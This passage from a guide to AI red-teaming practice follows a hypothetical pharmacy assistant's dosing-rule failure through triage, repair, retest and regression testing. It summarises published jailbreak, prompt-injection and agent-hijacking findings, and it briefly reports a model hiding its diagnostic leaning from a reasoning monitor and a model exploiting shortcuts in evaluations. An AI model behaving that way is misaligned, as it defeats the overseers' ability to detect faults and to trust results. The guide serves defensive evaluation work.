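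An older scale has the same gap. Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. In a later copy of Microsoft's table, planting hidden instructions in a model's input is rated critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and one step lower if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft classes the problem as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. A wrong dose would fall into this category. Companies that test a safety policy will probably have to write most of their severity scale themselves.

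### When raters disagree

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that AI developers use unpublished criteria to grade the jailbreaks outsiders send them, and that a flaw one developer rates as most severe might barely interest another. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, reports that they listen but dispute severity. Both writers are on the finders' side, but a developer that grades its own safeguards does have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. The writers want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrules the expert, they want its leadership to sign the decision and the published statistics to include it.

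The pharmacy can copy this on a small scale. Two of the outside reviewers rate each finding separately before they discuss it, and each writes a sentence explaining the rating. If their ratings differ, they compare reasons, which often shows that they had pictured different customers. If they still disagree, a third outsider chooses between the two ratings, and the ticket records both ratings and the third reviewer's choice. The ticket carries the higher rating until the disagreement is resolved. Engineers can supply facts about ease and reach and can object in writing, but they have no vote.

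### Tickets for the policy's authors

Raters sometimes agree on what the assistant did and how dangerous it was, but disagree on whether it broke the rule. A ticket for this kind of finding belongs to the policy's owner, because an engineer would have to invent the rule before enforcing it. The pharmacy already has two such cases: the child whose parent gives no name, and the matching row of the leaflet's dosing table.

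When researchers turn broad policies into test prompts, it can be unclear whether complying with a prompt breaks the policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rule on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rule for one prompt, would clearly be acceptable for two, and would be borderline for seven. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and concluded that the models were failing to uphold an explicit prohibition. On the later reading, much of that figure reflects doubt about what the rule forbids.

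A policy ticket gets a severity and a due date like any other, because the child is still at risk while the rule is being rewritten. The engineers may add a temporary guardrail in the meantime. The policy's owner could close an embarrassing finding by rewriting the rule to allow the behavior, so the ticket should record the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The ticket closes only after a reviewer has tested the assistant against the new rule.

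### One ticket in full

To measure how often the nurse's finding recurs, the team runs 30 new conversations of the same kind. The assistant follows the rule in its first answer in all 30, but in nine it later gives a dose for one child.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Dosing rule lapses in long conversations |
| System | Test copy of the new version, customer's chat window, all guardrails on. The daily settings record gives the supplier's model version and the versions of the standing instructions and filters. |
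| Clause broken | "The assistant must not calculate a prescription dose for a named child." |
| Failure class | The assistant follows the rule in its first answer. Later in a long conversation it gives a dose worked out for one child, and the output filter does not stop it. |
| Suspected cause | Unknown |
| Reproduction | 9 of 30 fresh attempts, or 30% (95% interval about 17% to 48%) |
| Who could be harmed | A child whose parent or carer acts on the answer. An overdose could be serious. |
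| Ease and reach | No skill needed. Any customer who talks at length about a child's medicine could meet it. The live-service team is to find out how many do. |
| Severity | Critical. The first two raters chose high and critical; the third chose critical, because the customer does not have to try. |
| Live service | The duty manager knows, and the engineers are checking whether the current version has the same fault. |
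| Evidence | Restricted store, by file number: the original reports and all 30 attempts |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the assistant's instructions and filters, by name |
| Due date | Ten working days after opening. Only management may extend it, with a written reason. |
| Closing condition | After the repair, a reviewer other than the owner repeats the conversation and its close variants, often enough for a clean result to mean something, and gets no dose for one child. The assistant still gives the leaflet's information and refers the parent. |

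The interval comes from Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For a failure rate p in n attempts, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.3 and n = 30, this gives a range of 16.7% to 47.9%. The range is wide because 30 attempts are few, but it is narrow enough to act on, since even the lower end is about one long conversation in six. It allows only for chance, so the true rate could lie outside it if real customers talk differently from the reviewers or if the reviewers marked some answers wrongly. The result also does not mean that 30% of customers would get a dose, because most may ask one question and leave.

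A single-question test would have missed this weakness in all 30 conversations. An Anthropic research paper of 13 November 2026 reportedly criticises current safety tests for this reason. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company wants tests that follow a model's behaviour as a conversation develops.

### Why the numbers don't compare

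If next year's exercise produces nine tickets instead of 17, the chain can't conclude from the count alone that its assistant has become safer. It may have, but the new reviewers may have spent fewer hours, or someone may have merged duplicates more freely. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. A team can also report more failures because it has become better at finding them.

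Dividing failures by attempts doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates what would happen to patients outside the trial. They say rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately.

Published studies break the first condition by counting attempts differently. In one, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, and an established method succeeded on 31%. But the new method could choose from 392 answers to each request, while the established one had a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of counting as a success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak,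 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model set to give varied answers. At least one answer counted as a success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

The pharmacy's own ticket can cause the same confusion. The assistant fails in 30% of long conversations. If a carer has five of them, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A supplier might quote the first figure in a brochure and a critic might quote the second, although both describe the same behaviour.

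The second condition fails when the judge marking the answers makes different mistakes on different systems. The measured failure rate is the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches, plus the share of answers that are safe times the share of those it wrongly flags. For example, two systems might both fail half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and flags 30% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's failures and flags 16% of its safe answers, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so reporting only its overall accuracy would hide the problem.

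Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend these objections to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. The nurse's finding is enough to justify a repair without any comparison. The chain can compare failure rates before and after that repair if both tests use the same kind of conversation, number of tries and marking. To compare its assistant with another company's, it would need the other company's tests to match in these ways too.

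Even then, someone may later want to count differently, for example per customer instead of per conversation, which is rarely possible from a published percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because existing logs lacked the detail for a fresh analysis. The pharmacy should therefore store every attempt separately, including the 21 long conversations in which the assistant never gave a dose.

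## Turning a finding into a change to the guardrails

The owner of the nurse's ticket has ten working days, and the suspected cause is listed as unknown. The owner could write a filter that afternoon, and the assistant would probably stop giving doses to grandmothers. But without knowing why the assistant gave them, the owner can't predict which harmless answers the filter will block, or whether the fault will come back in a slightly different conversation.

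### Finding the layer at fault

The policy itself may be at fault, so the pharmacy's policy owner settles the two unclear cases before anyone changes the software. The new clause forbids the assistant to "calculate or select a prescription dose for a particular child, with or without a name", but lets it show the leaflet's complete dosing table. This decision comes first because nobody can count false refusals until the policy is clear about which requests it allows.

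The behavior the nurse found breaks the rule under either wording, so a guardrail failed. The engineers replay the failed conversations on the test copy and change one thing at a time. They run each version several times.

| What the engineers change | What happens | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| They ask the last question alone, in a new conversation | The assistant declines and refers the carer to a pharmacist | The model can follow the rule, so the length of the conversation matters |
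| They repeat the standing instructions just before the last question | The assistant usually declines | The instructions lose their effect as the conversation grows |
| They pass the filter the whole conversation instead of the last exchange | The filter flags the dose | The filter recognises a dose for one child, but normally gets too little text to know there is a child |

Two guardrails failed together, and repairing only one would leave the assistant dependent on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need more than one mitigation. In one of their cases, an outdated component in a video-processing product gave attackers a way to reach internal systems. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network, so that another similar flaw would do less damage.

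A developer can run more of these experiments than a deployer because it controls more layers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let the UK's AI Security Institute switch off individual protections to test the others separately. The institute's findings included gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful text enter or leave without triggering moderation. Retraining the filter would not have closed those gaps, because the text never reached it.

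Two similar drops in a score can also have different causes. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 describes a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning. The monitor's results worsened on two sets of health questions, so staff read the individual errors. On one set, the monitor had mistaken an answer the model merely considered for the one it chose. On the other, the model leaned towards the patient's own diagnosis without showing this in its reasoning, so the monitor had little to detect. Rewording the monitor's instructions brought only a limited improvement on the first set and could hardly have helped with the second.

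The engineers should also measure how often the model fails without the new protection. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report results from before and after adding safety measures, since most published only one or the other. They had no access to unprotected models, so they used a chemistry knowledge test as a substitute. They gave four models, now outdated, this test and a set of dangerous requests. Three complied with fewer than 15% of the requests. One of these, o1, scored 70–75% on the knowledge test, so its safety depended on its refusals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45% and had less knowledge to reveal.

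### What each repair costs

Once the engineers know which layer failed, they usually still have a choice of fixes. The comparison below is a rough guide for a company that deploys somebody else's model.

| Repair | Speed | Breadth | False refusals | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the policy | A day, if one person has the authority | Every case under the clause, once a guardrail enforces the new wording | Can go up or down | Lasts until the next revision |
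| Change the standing instructions | The same day | Every conversation in the product | Moderate; the model may become too cautious on nearby subjects | Weak in long conversations, and may change when the supplier updates the model |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months, usually by the supplier | The widest, including wordings nobody listed | Hard to predict, and may appear on unrelated subjects | Good for that version; the next one needs checking |
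| Add a filter | Days | Whatever it has learned to recognise | High if the filter is crude | Survives a change of model, but people find ways round it |
| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes | Stops the action completely, but not harmful text | Everyone loses the function | Very good while it stays off |
| Monitor accounts | Days to set up, then continuous work | Repeated misuse, but rarely a single question | Few, though staff may suspend innocent users | Depends on staffing, and a user can open another account |

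Filters have the best published figures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the input and output filters that the company had earlier trained on artificial examples. A summary of that earlier work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38% but needed 23.7% more computing power.

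In a public trial with 339 active participants, the system held for five days before four people got through all eight levels. Anthropic says no system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so a company that adds a filter should budget for maintaining it.

Account monitoring is slower in practice than it looks on paper. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly asked four chatbots for help with planning attacks and got usable information from each within 12 hours of testing. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Monitoring would help even less with the nurse's finding, because a grandmother who asks once shows no pattern of misuse. But the records can show how many customers have long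 conversations about a child's medicine.

A company can avoid some false refusals by giving different users different limits. OpenAI encourages security professionals to apply for versions of its models with fewer safeguards, so that strict settings for the public don't stop them from defending their own software. The pharmacy chain could give its pharmacists a separate tool that calculates doses, while keeping the strict rule for customers. It would then have to check who gets a staff login.

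### When a quick filter isn't enough

A filter is often the right first response because it can stop the harm while engineers look for the cause. It may also be enough on its own if the failure is mild, has one recognisable form and seldom occurs. A deeper repair should follow if any of these is true:

- The same weakness keeps turning up in new wording.
- The model still produces the forbidden answer often, and only the filter prevents customers from seeing it.
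- The filter blocks many permitted requests.
- The failure could seriously injure someone.
- The model can act through a tool before a filter has checked the result.

Anthropic has made both kinds of repair. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that used hidden instructions to get past early filters, a weakness the company patched. The government testers also found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many forbidden requests) that disguised the harmful exchange. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that disguise, though it gives no figures showing how much better the new structure worked.

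The deeper repair needs its own ticket, with an owner and a due date, and the filter needs an expiry date. Otherwise the repair stops seeming urgent once the failures are no longer visible, and the temporary filter stays for years. If the supplier has to make the deeper repair, the chain's owner is responsible for reporting the weakness and pressing for progress, and the filter stays until the supplier delivers the repair.

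### The pharmacy's two fixes

Before changing anything, the chain assembles 400 questions that the policy allows, including requests for leaflet information, for the complete dosing table and for an adult's own medicine. A pharmacist outside the product team confirms that each one is allowed. The assistant refuses 12 of them, or 3.0%.

The first fix is a crude output filter that blocks any answer containing an amount of medicine once a customer has mentioned a child. It stops the doses in the saved conversations, but false refusals rise to 34, or 8.5%. The newly refused messages include requests for the leaflet's table and a mother's question about her own tablets.

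An increase from 12 to 34 refusals on the same 400 questions is very unlikely to be chance. Only the questions whose outcome changed count as evidence. That evidence is weakest if the assistant now answers all 12 questions it used to refuse and refuses 34 others, which makes 46 changes, 34 of them for the worse. If the fix had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about once in 600 trials.

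The first fix fails because the ticket's closing condition requires the assistant to keep giving leaflet information, and the charter rates a failure to do so as a medium finding. With the filter, the assistant would leave about one additional permitted question in 18 unanswered. Some of the parents asking would ring a pharmacist, but others might guess, so the filter could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

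If customers were already using this version, the chain might reasonably have accepted 34 refusals for a few days. But it is still a test copy, so no child benefits from rushing. If the live version turns out to have the same fault, its manager can switch off answers about children's medicines in the meantime.

The second fix takes longer because it deals with both causes. The software now repeats the dosing rule to the model as the conversation grows, and the filter receives the whole conversation instead of only the last exchange. The filter checks for a dose calculated or selected for one child, so the complete table can pass. False refusals stand at 14, or 3.5%.

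Two extra refusals could easily be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real increase. In the least favourable case, with 14 new refusals and 12 earlier ones that no longer occur, the 95% interval for the increase extends to about three percentage points. The chain accepts that uncertainty and asks the live-service team to watch for complaints after release. The repair can now go to a retest.

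The mix of questions also affects these rates, because a model is much more likely to refuse a harmless request by mistake when the request comes close to a rule. If only 100 of the 400 questions concerned children's medicines and all 22 new refusals under the first fix were in that group, its rate would have risen by 22 points, while the overall rate rose by 5.5. A list padded with questions about opening hours would hide this increase. For the same reason, the pharmacy's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.38%.

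Researchers who design defences increasingly report both how well a defence resists attacks and how often it refuses harmless requests. Both measures are needed because an assistant that refused everything would come first on resistance alone. *TERM* (2026), for example, proposes a new defence against jailbreaks and plots it with seven others on both measures. The new defence does best on both for all three main models tested. Its inventors ran the comparison, so somebody else needs to repeat it, but a company could use the same kind of plot to choose between its own fixes.

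### Who closes the ticket

An engineer can mark a repair as ready, but only the reviewer who found the fault or another independent reviewer may close the ticket. The finder knows how the failure happened and can tell whether an answer that looks different has the same fault. Another reviewer is more likely to try variants the finder didn't think of. The pharmacy's charter lets reviewers leave once they hand over their findings, so the company secretary pays the nurse for extra hours or chooses someone else. The engineers don't see the new variants beforehand.

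The retester reports that the failure is gone, that it remains, or that the test was inconclusive. If the test was inconclusive, the ticket stays open, however confident the owner is. The number of clean attempts needed to show that a failure is gone depends on how often it used to occur.

A retest must also use the version that customers will get. The UK's AI Security Institute could not do this with GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the ticket would still be open under the pharmacy's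 rule.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. It plans to repeat the tests on the released model and report any differences, which is sensible because a small change can alter what a model refuses.

OpenAI's response to the Government Accountability Office's tests has other weaknesses as a retest. The company sent the requests behind 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but the office did not independently verify the result. OpenAI also reused known requests, which someone planning an attack would vary. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that all four companies wrote to the office describing their work to strengthen safeguards. Their statements may be accurate, but a retest would provide better evidence.

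Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the ideal sequence in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as testing, then fixes, then more testing before developers decide on a release. The pharmacy's management follows this sequence and decides on the new version only after the retests on both critical tickets are complete.

Not every finding is worth repairing. A fix for a slightly ambiguous sentence about storing a syrup might cause more confusion than the sentence does. The chain can then accept the risk, but a ticket that simply sits untouched for a year doesn't count as accepted. Someone has to decide, and the ticket records:

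- what still goes wrong, how often, and who could be harmed;
- why the chain isn't repairing it, and any temporary protection;
- the name of the person who accepts the risk, with a signature and date;
- the date on which the acceptance expires.

The signatory should be a senior person who would have to answer for an injury. Neither the ticket's owner nor whoever promised the release date can sign. At the pharmacy, a member of management signs after advice from the chief pharmacist. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which concerns developers of the largest models, likewise has separate headings for deciding whether to accept a risk and for allocating responsibility.

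The expiry date matters because the reasons for accepting a risk can go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how a model is deployed and on the wider risk landscape. An ambiguous sentence that confuses ten customers a month may confuse a thousand after an advertising campaign. The ticket reopens automatically on the expiry date. Renewing the acceptance requires a new test and a new signature, so a successor can't simply inherit the old decision.

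### OpenAI's repairs with two government institutes

The fullest public account of findings leading to repairs came in September 2025, when OpenAI described the results of its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements.

In July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and attacked it after release. The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but later combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged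 in.

CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If somebody had rated the two flaws when they first looked harmless, the repair might have taken months. A ticket's severity rating should therefore stay open to revision, especially when the flaw could combine with another finding.

OpenAI's work with the British institute took longer and covered protections against biological misuse. It began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

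The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to repairs in different layers:

- Engineers changed the product, including the configuration gaps that let text bypass moderation.
- OpenAI corrected the way its software enforced parts of its policy.
- It gave some of its classifiers further training, and tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that the institute had found.

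OpenAI says the institute thought the complete moderation system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This is a good argument for combining filters with account enforcement, since neither has to be perfect if attackers need many attempts to get past the filters.

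The case meets much of the closing rule, because the British institute attacked the repaired system. The account is less complete about the flaws CAISI found and mentions no retest after the one-day fix. It also omits how many of the dozen reports OpenAI closed, how far attack success rates fell and whether false refusals rose. The two institutes support the general story. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and the UK AISI welcomed the accounts. But both refer readers to the companies' posts for the details.

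Close cooperation gave the testers information that no attacker would have. This helped them find weaknesses quickly but made their success a poor guide to the danger from ordinary users, as OpenAI itself points out.

### Measuring the queue

To judge how well a company handles its findings, management needs figures on the whole queue of tickets, broken down by severity level, rather than one example of a fast repair.

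| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Median days from opening the ticket to passing the retest | It leaves out tickets that are still open |
| Share overdue | Open tickets past their due date, divided by all open tickets | Someone may keep extending the dates |
| Share reopened | Closed tickets whose failure came back within six months, divided by all closed tickets | Nobody may have looked for the failure again |
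| Share accepted | Accepted risks, divided by all tickets that have reached a decision | One accepted critical risk counts as much as one low risk |
| Share independently retested | Tickets closed after a retest by the finder or another independent reviewer, divided by all tickets closed as fixed | The retest may have been too easy |

The time to fix should run until a successful retest, because stopping the clock when a repair is installed gives the owner credit for repairs that fail. A team that reports only closed tickets can also improve its figure by neglecting the difficult ones. Suppose a team closes five tickets in 4, 5, 6, 8 and 30 days, for a median of 6, while two others have been open for more than 60 days. Including those two raises the median to 8 days, and it would keep rising if more old tickets stayed open.

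A low share of reopened tickets may reflect good repairs or weak testing, so it should appear next to the share that independent reviewers retested. The share of tickets accepted rather than repaired is easier to misuse. If it rises just before a release, management should read each acceptance and check who signed it.

The pharmacy has too few tickets for percentages to be very useful. With two critical tickets, the share reopened can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The pharmacy's managers should read the critical and high tickets each week instead, and leave percentages for a year with more tickets.

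### What companies document in public

Outsiders can't see a developer's queue, but they can check whether published findings lead to published repairs. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard, did this on a large scale.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding came from a test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Most of the 1,120 findings did not describe a danger that a company could act on.

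Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each one. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) and found one for the other 25.

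The definition is rightly strict. General assurances that safeguards have improved, like those the companies gave the Government Accountability Office, would probably not meet it, because nobody could match them to a particular danger. But deciding what is "proportionate" requires judgement, and another team might draw the line elsewhere.

A company may have responded to a finding without announcing it. It may have repaired the fault quietly to avoid helping attackers, or replaced the model altogether. It may also have heard about the same weakness from several testers and credited none of them. OpenAI's public account of its work with the British institute mentions more than a dozen reports but describes only a few repairs, so an outsider can't match most of the reports to a change. Brundage and colleagues observe more generally that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers'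 safety claims are accurate.

The reply is sound, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the public evidence. If their classification is right, at most 154 findings went without a proportionate response, and the true number could be much lower. It would therefore be wrong to claim that companies ignore 86% of dangerous findings. But a company that relies on outside testing to reassure the public can't expect much credit for repairs it keeps secret.

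The sample may also make the companies look better than they should, because it contains only published reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements with assessors include an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public. Those findings could never enter the Belfer Center's count. A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem was fixed, since the definition doesn't require a retest.

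The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

A developer could act on part of that recommendation without waiting for a law. For each outside finding, it could publish the type of failure, the date of the report, who retested it, and whether the developer fixed the fault, accepted the risk or disputes the finding. OpenAI could probably have listed its dozen British reports this way in 2025 without helping anyone repeat an attack.

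## Turning a finding into a regression test

The pharmacy's retester holds 30 new conversations like the nurse's, and the assistant never gives a dose for an individual child. If it still failed in three out of ten conversations, as it did when the ticket opened, the chance of 30 clean conversations would be 0.7³⁰, or about one in 44,000. The repair has clearly worked on this version. But the chain will keep changing the assistant after the ticket closes, and an engineer who later shortens the standing instructions may not know about the nurse's case.

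The fault can come back without any visible change to the product's code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a new model version, prompt template or set of reference documents can alter the answers of assistants built into products such as clinical research platforms. The pharmacy is exposed to all three, since manufacturers also revise their leaflets. Zhou's framework draws on earlier literature and product experience, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

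### Writing the cases

The first step is to state the required behaviour so that someone who never saw the ticket can check any answer against it. For the nurse's ticket, the statement is the revised clause on children's doses, including all three of its duties, and it applies to every turn of the conversation. The statement shouldn't prescribe wording, because a model phrases the same answer differently each time.

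A test that stored only the nurse's conversation would show only whether the assistant could handle that conversation, so the writers build a family of variants around the failure class. They keep the feature that caused trouble, a long conversation, and change details that might differ between real customers: who is asking, which medicine they ask about, when the child's age and weight come up, and what the person talks about in between.

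*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for assistants that use tools. Its scenarios involve users with harmless or ambiguous intentions, and it measures how thoroughly a test set covers the unsafe possibilities. The pharmacy can do a crude version of this with a grid of medicines against kinds of customer, where an empty column for antibiotics would be obvious.

Developers have turned red-team examples into tests for several years. Microsoft used examples from its Bing Chat rounds as seeds for much larger measurement sets, according to the Frontier Model Forum. At OpenAI, open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in areas such as misleading images. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff then had GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones the reviewers had used. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model in front of the image generator had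 refused or sufficiently rewritten each forbidden request.

The pharmacy can also have a model draft variants, provided a pharmacist reads them before they go into the test. Some drafts will be requests the policy allows, and others will differ only in the child's name.

Long conversations are harder to test repeatably because the customer's next line depends on what the assistant just said. A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it stops making sense if a new version of the assistant answers differently. A second model can play the parent and respond naturally, but the pharmacy chain must then record that model's version too. The chain could use scripts for most cases and a simulated parent for the rest.

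### Evidence for growing a test set

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) studied people who write standing instructions for language models. They first interviewed five practitioners, whose test cases were often just a list of examples in a shared document. The three developers on one team tried roughly 100 queries over an hour or two and settled on their instructions if the results looked good.

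Lee and Kahng built a system that turns each failure into stored tests. The user marks an answer as wrong and writes down why. The system generates three similar inputs, which the user labels to see whether the explanation holds beyond the first case. The system then proposes a change to the instructions and reruns every stored case on the old and new versions side by side.

In a test of the system, 16 university students had ten minutes per task to write a content moderation policy. Their test sets averaged 14.2 cases with the full system and 7.9 with a plain editor. With the full system, 52% of the cases exposed a failure, compared with 27% with the plain editor. The students then labelled 20 real comments that had not been used in the task. The model's decisions matched their labels better with the full system, with an F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms) of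 0.69, compared with 0.56 with the plain editor.

The plain editor also lacked the automatic suggestions, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from storing and growing the tests. A simulation with fixed moderation rules addresses that question more directly. One round of revision raised accuracy on held-out comments from 0.403 to 0.502 when it included the written reason and the similar cases, but only to 0.428 without them. In a separate run of eight rounds, accuracy levelled off at about 0.59, so the instructions still produced the wrong decision on roughly two comments in five. Similar cases seem to help a repair work beyond the original failure, but a growing test set doesn't guarantee a good policy.

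### Permitted twins and held-out cases

An assistant that refused every question about medicines would pass all the cases described so far. Each forbidden case therefore has a permitted twin with the same customer, medicine and conversation length, but the last request is for the leaflet's complete dosing table. Twins are a stricter check than unrelated harmless questions because they are closer to what the rule forbids.

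The pharmacy's writers produce 600 forbidden cases for the nurse's ticket, with their twins. The engineers work with half of them, and the company secretary keeps the other half in the restricted store. The engineers learn only how many of the withheld cases failed and in what general way, so that they can't tune the filter to particular conversations.

The test conversations should be split by situation, with all versions of a situation going either to the engineers or into the held-out set. If the writers produce ten versions of a conversation about a grandmother and an ear infection, and five go to the engineers and five into the held-out set, the engineers have in effect seen all ten.

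### Choosing and checking a grader

Nobody at the pharmacy can read hundreds of long conversations before every release, so software has to do most of the marking. A search for numbers followed by "ml" takes little compute but would flag the leaflet's own table. A language model can read the whole conversation and apply the clause, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

The chain checks its grader against human labels. Two pharmacists separately label 200 saved conversations, half of which contain a dose for one child, and settle their differences by consulting the clause. Failures are scarce after a repair, so the engineers run the old version to produce more. This also tests the cases themselves, because a suite that the old version could pass wouldn't detect the original failure.

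The grader catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags one of the 100 sound conversations. Wilson's method, also used in the nurse's ticket, gives a range of 83% to 94% for the true catch rate and 0.2% to 5.4% for the true false-alarm rate. The 200 conversations must not include any that the chain used to instruct the grader. In Lee and Kahng's system, the user's labels serve as examples for the automatic judge, and the user can override its verdicts. This improves the judge, but measuring its accuracy would require fresh labels.

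With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the grader will flag about three of 300 sound answers. If release required zero flags, a sound version would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). A person therefore reads everything the grader flags, and only confirmed failures count.

Missed failures are more serious because nobody looks for them. The grader may also miss the same kind of failure in every run. If it always overlooks doses expressed in spoonfuls, extra runs won't help, so reviewers should also read a sample of the passes. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which first suggested that the model could handle tasks of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours.

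### What a clean run proves

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of conversations like those in the test. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
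|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The pharmacy's retest of 30 conversations is therefore good evidence that the assistant no longer fails 30% of the time, but it can't rule out a failure rate of one in 11. The system that the practitioners tested with 100 queries could have had a failure rate of 3% even if every answer had been perfect.

The approximation 3/n is the "rule of three", which medical researchers use for complications they haven't yet observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) refers to a well-known 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

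Ordinary statistical software can give that wrong impression. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common methods, the bootstrap and Student's interval, return a range from zero to zero when every result is the same. The exact Clopper-Pearson method avoids this problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided form of this method to harmful output. That form replaces 0.05 with 0.025, giving 1.2% for 300 clean runs. Either figure is legitimate, but a report should state which one it uses.

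The same reasoning shows how many runs to plan. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate p, when the grader catches a share s of failures, the chain needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ps).

A test needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure that occurs 2% of the time, or 165 runs if the grader misses one failure in ten. The same miss rate raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 runs with no detected failures from 1.0% to 1.1%. Both corrections are small, provided the grader misses failures at random.

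### Why near-copies count for less

The formulas assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Ten conversations that differ only in the child's name aren't independent, because if the assistant handles one correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

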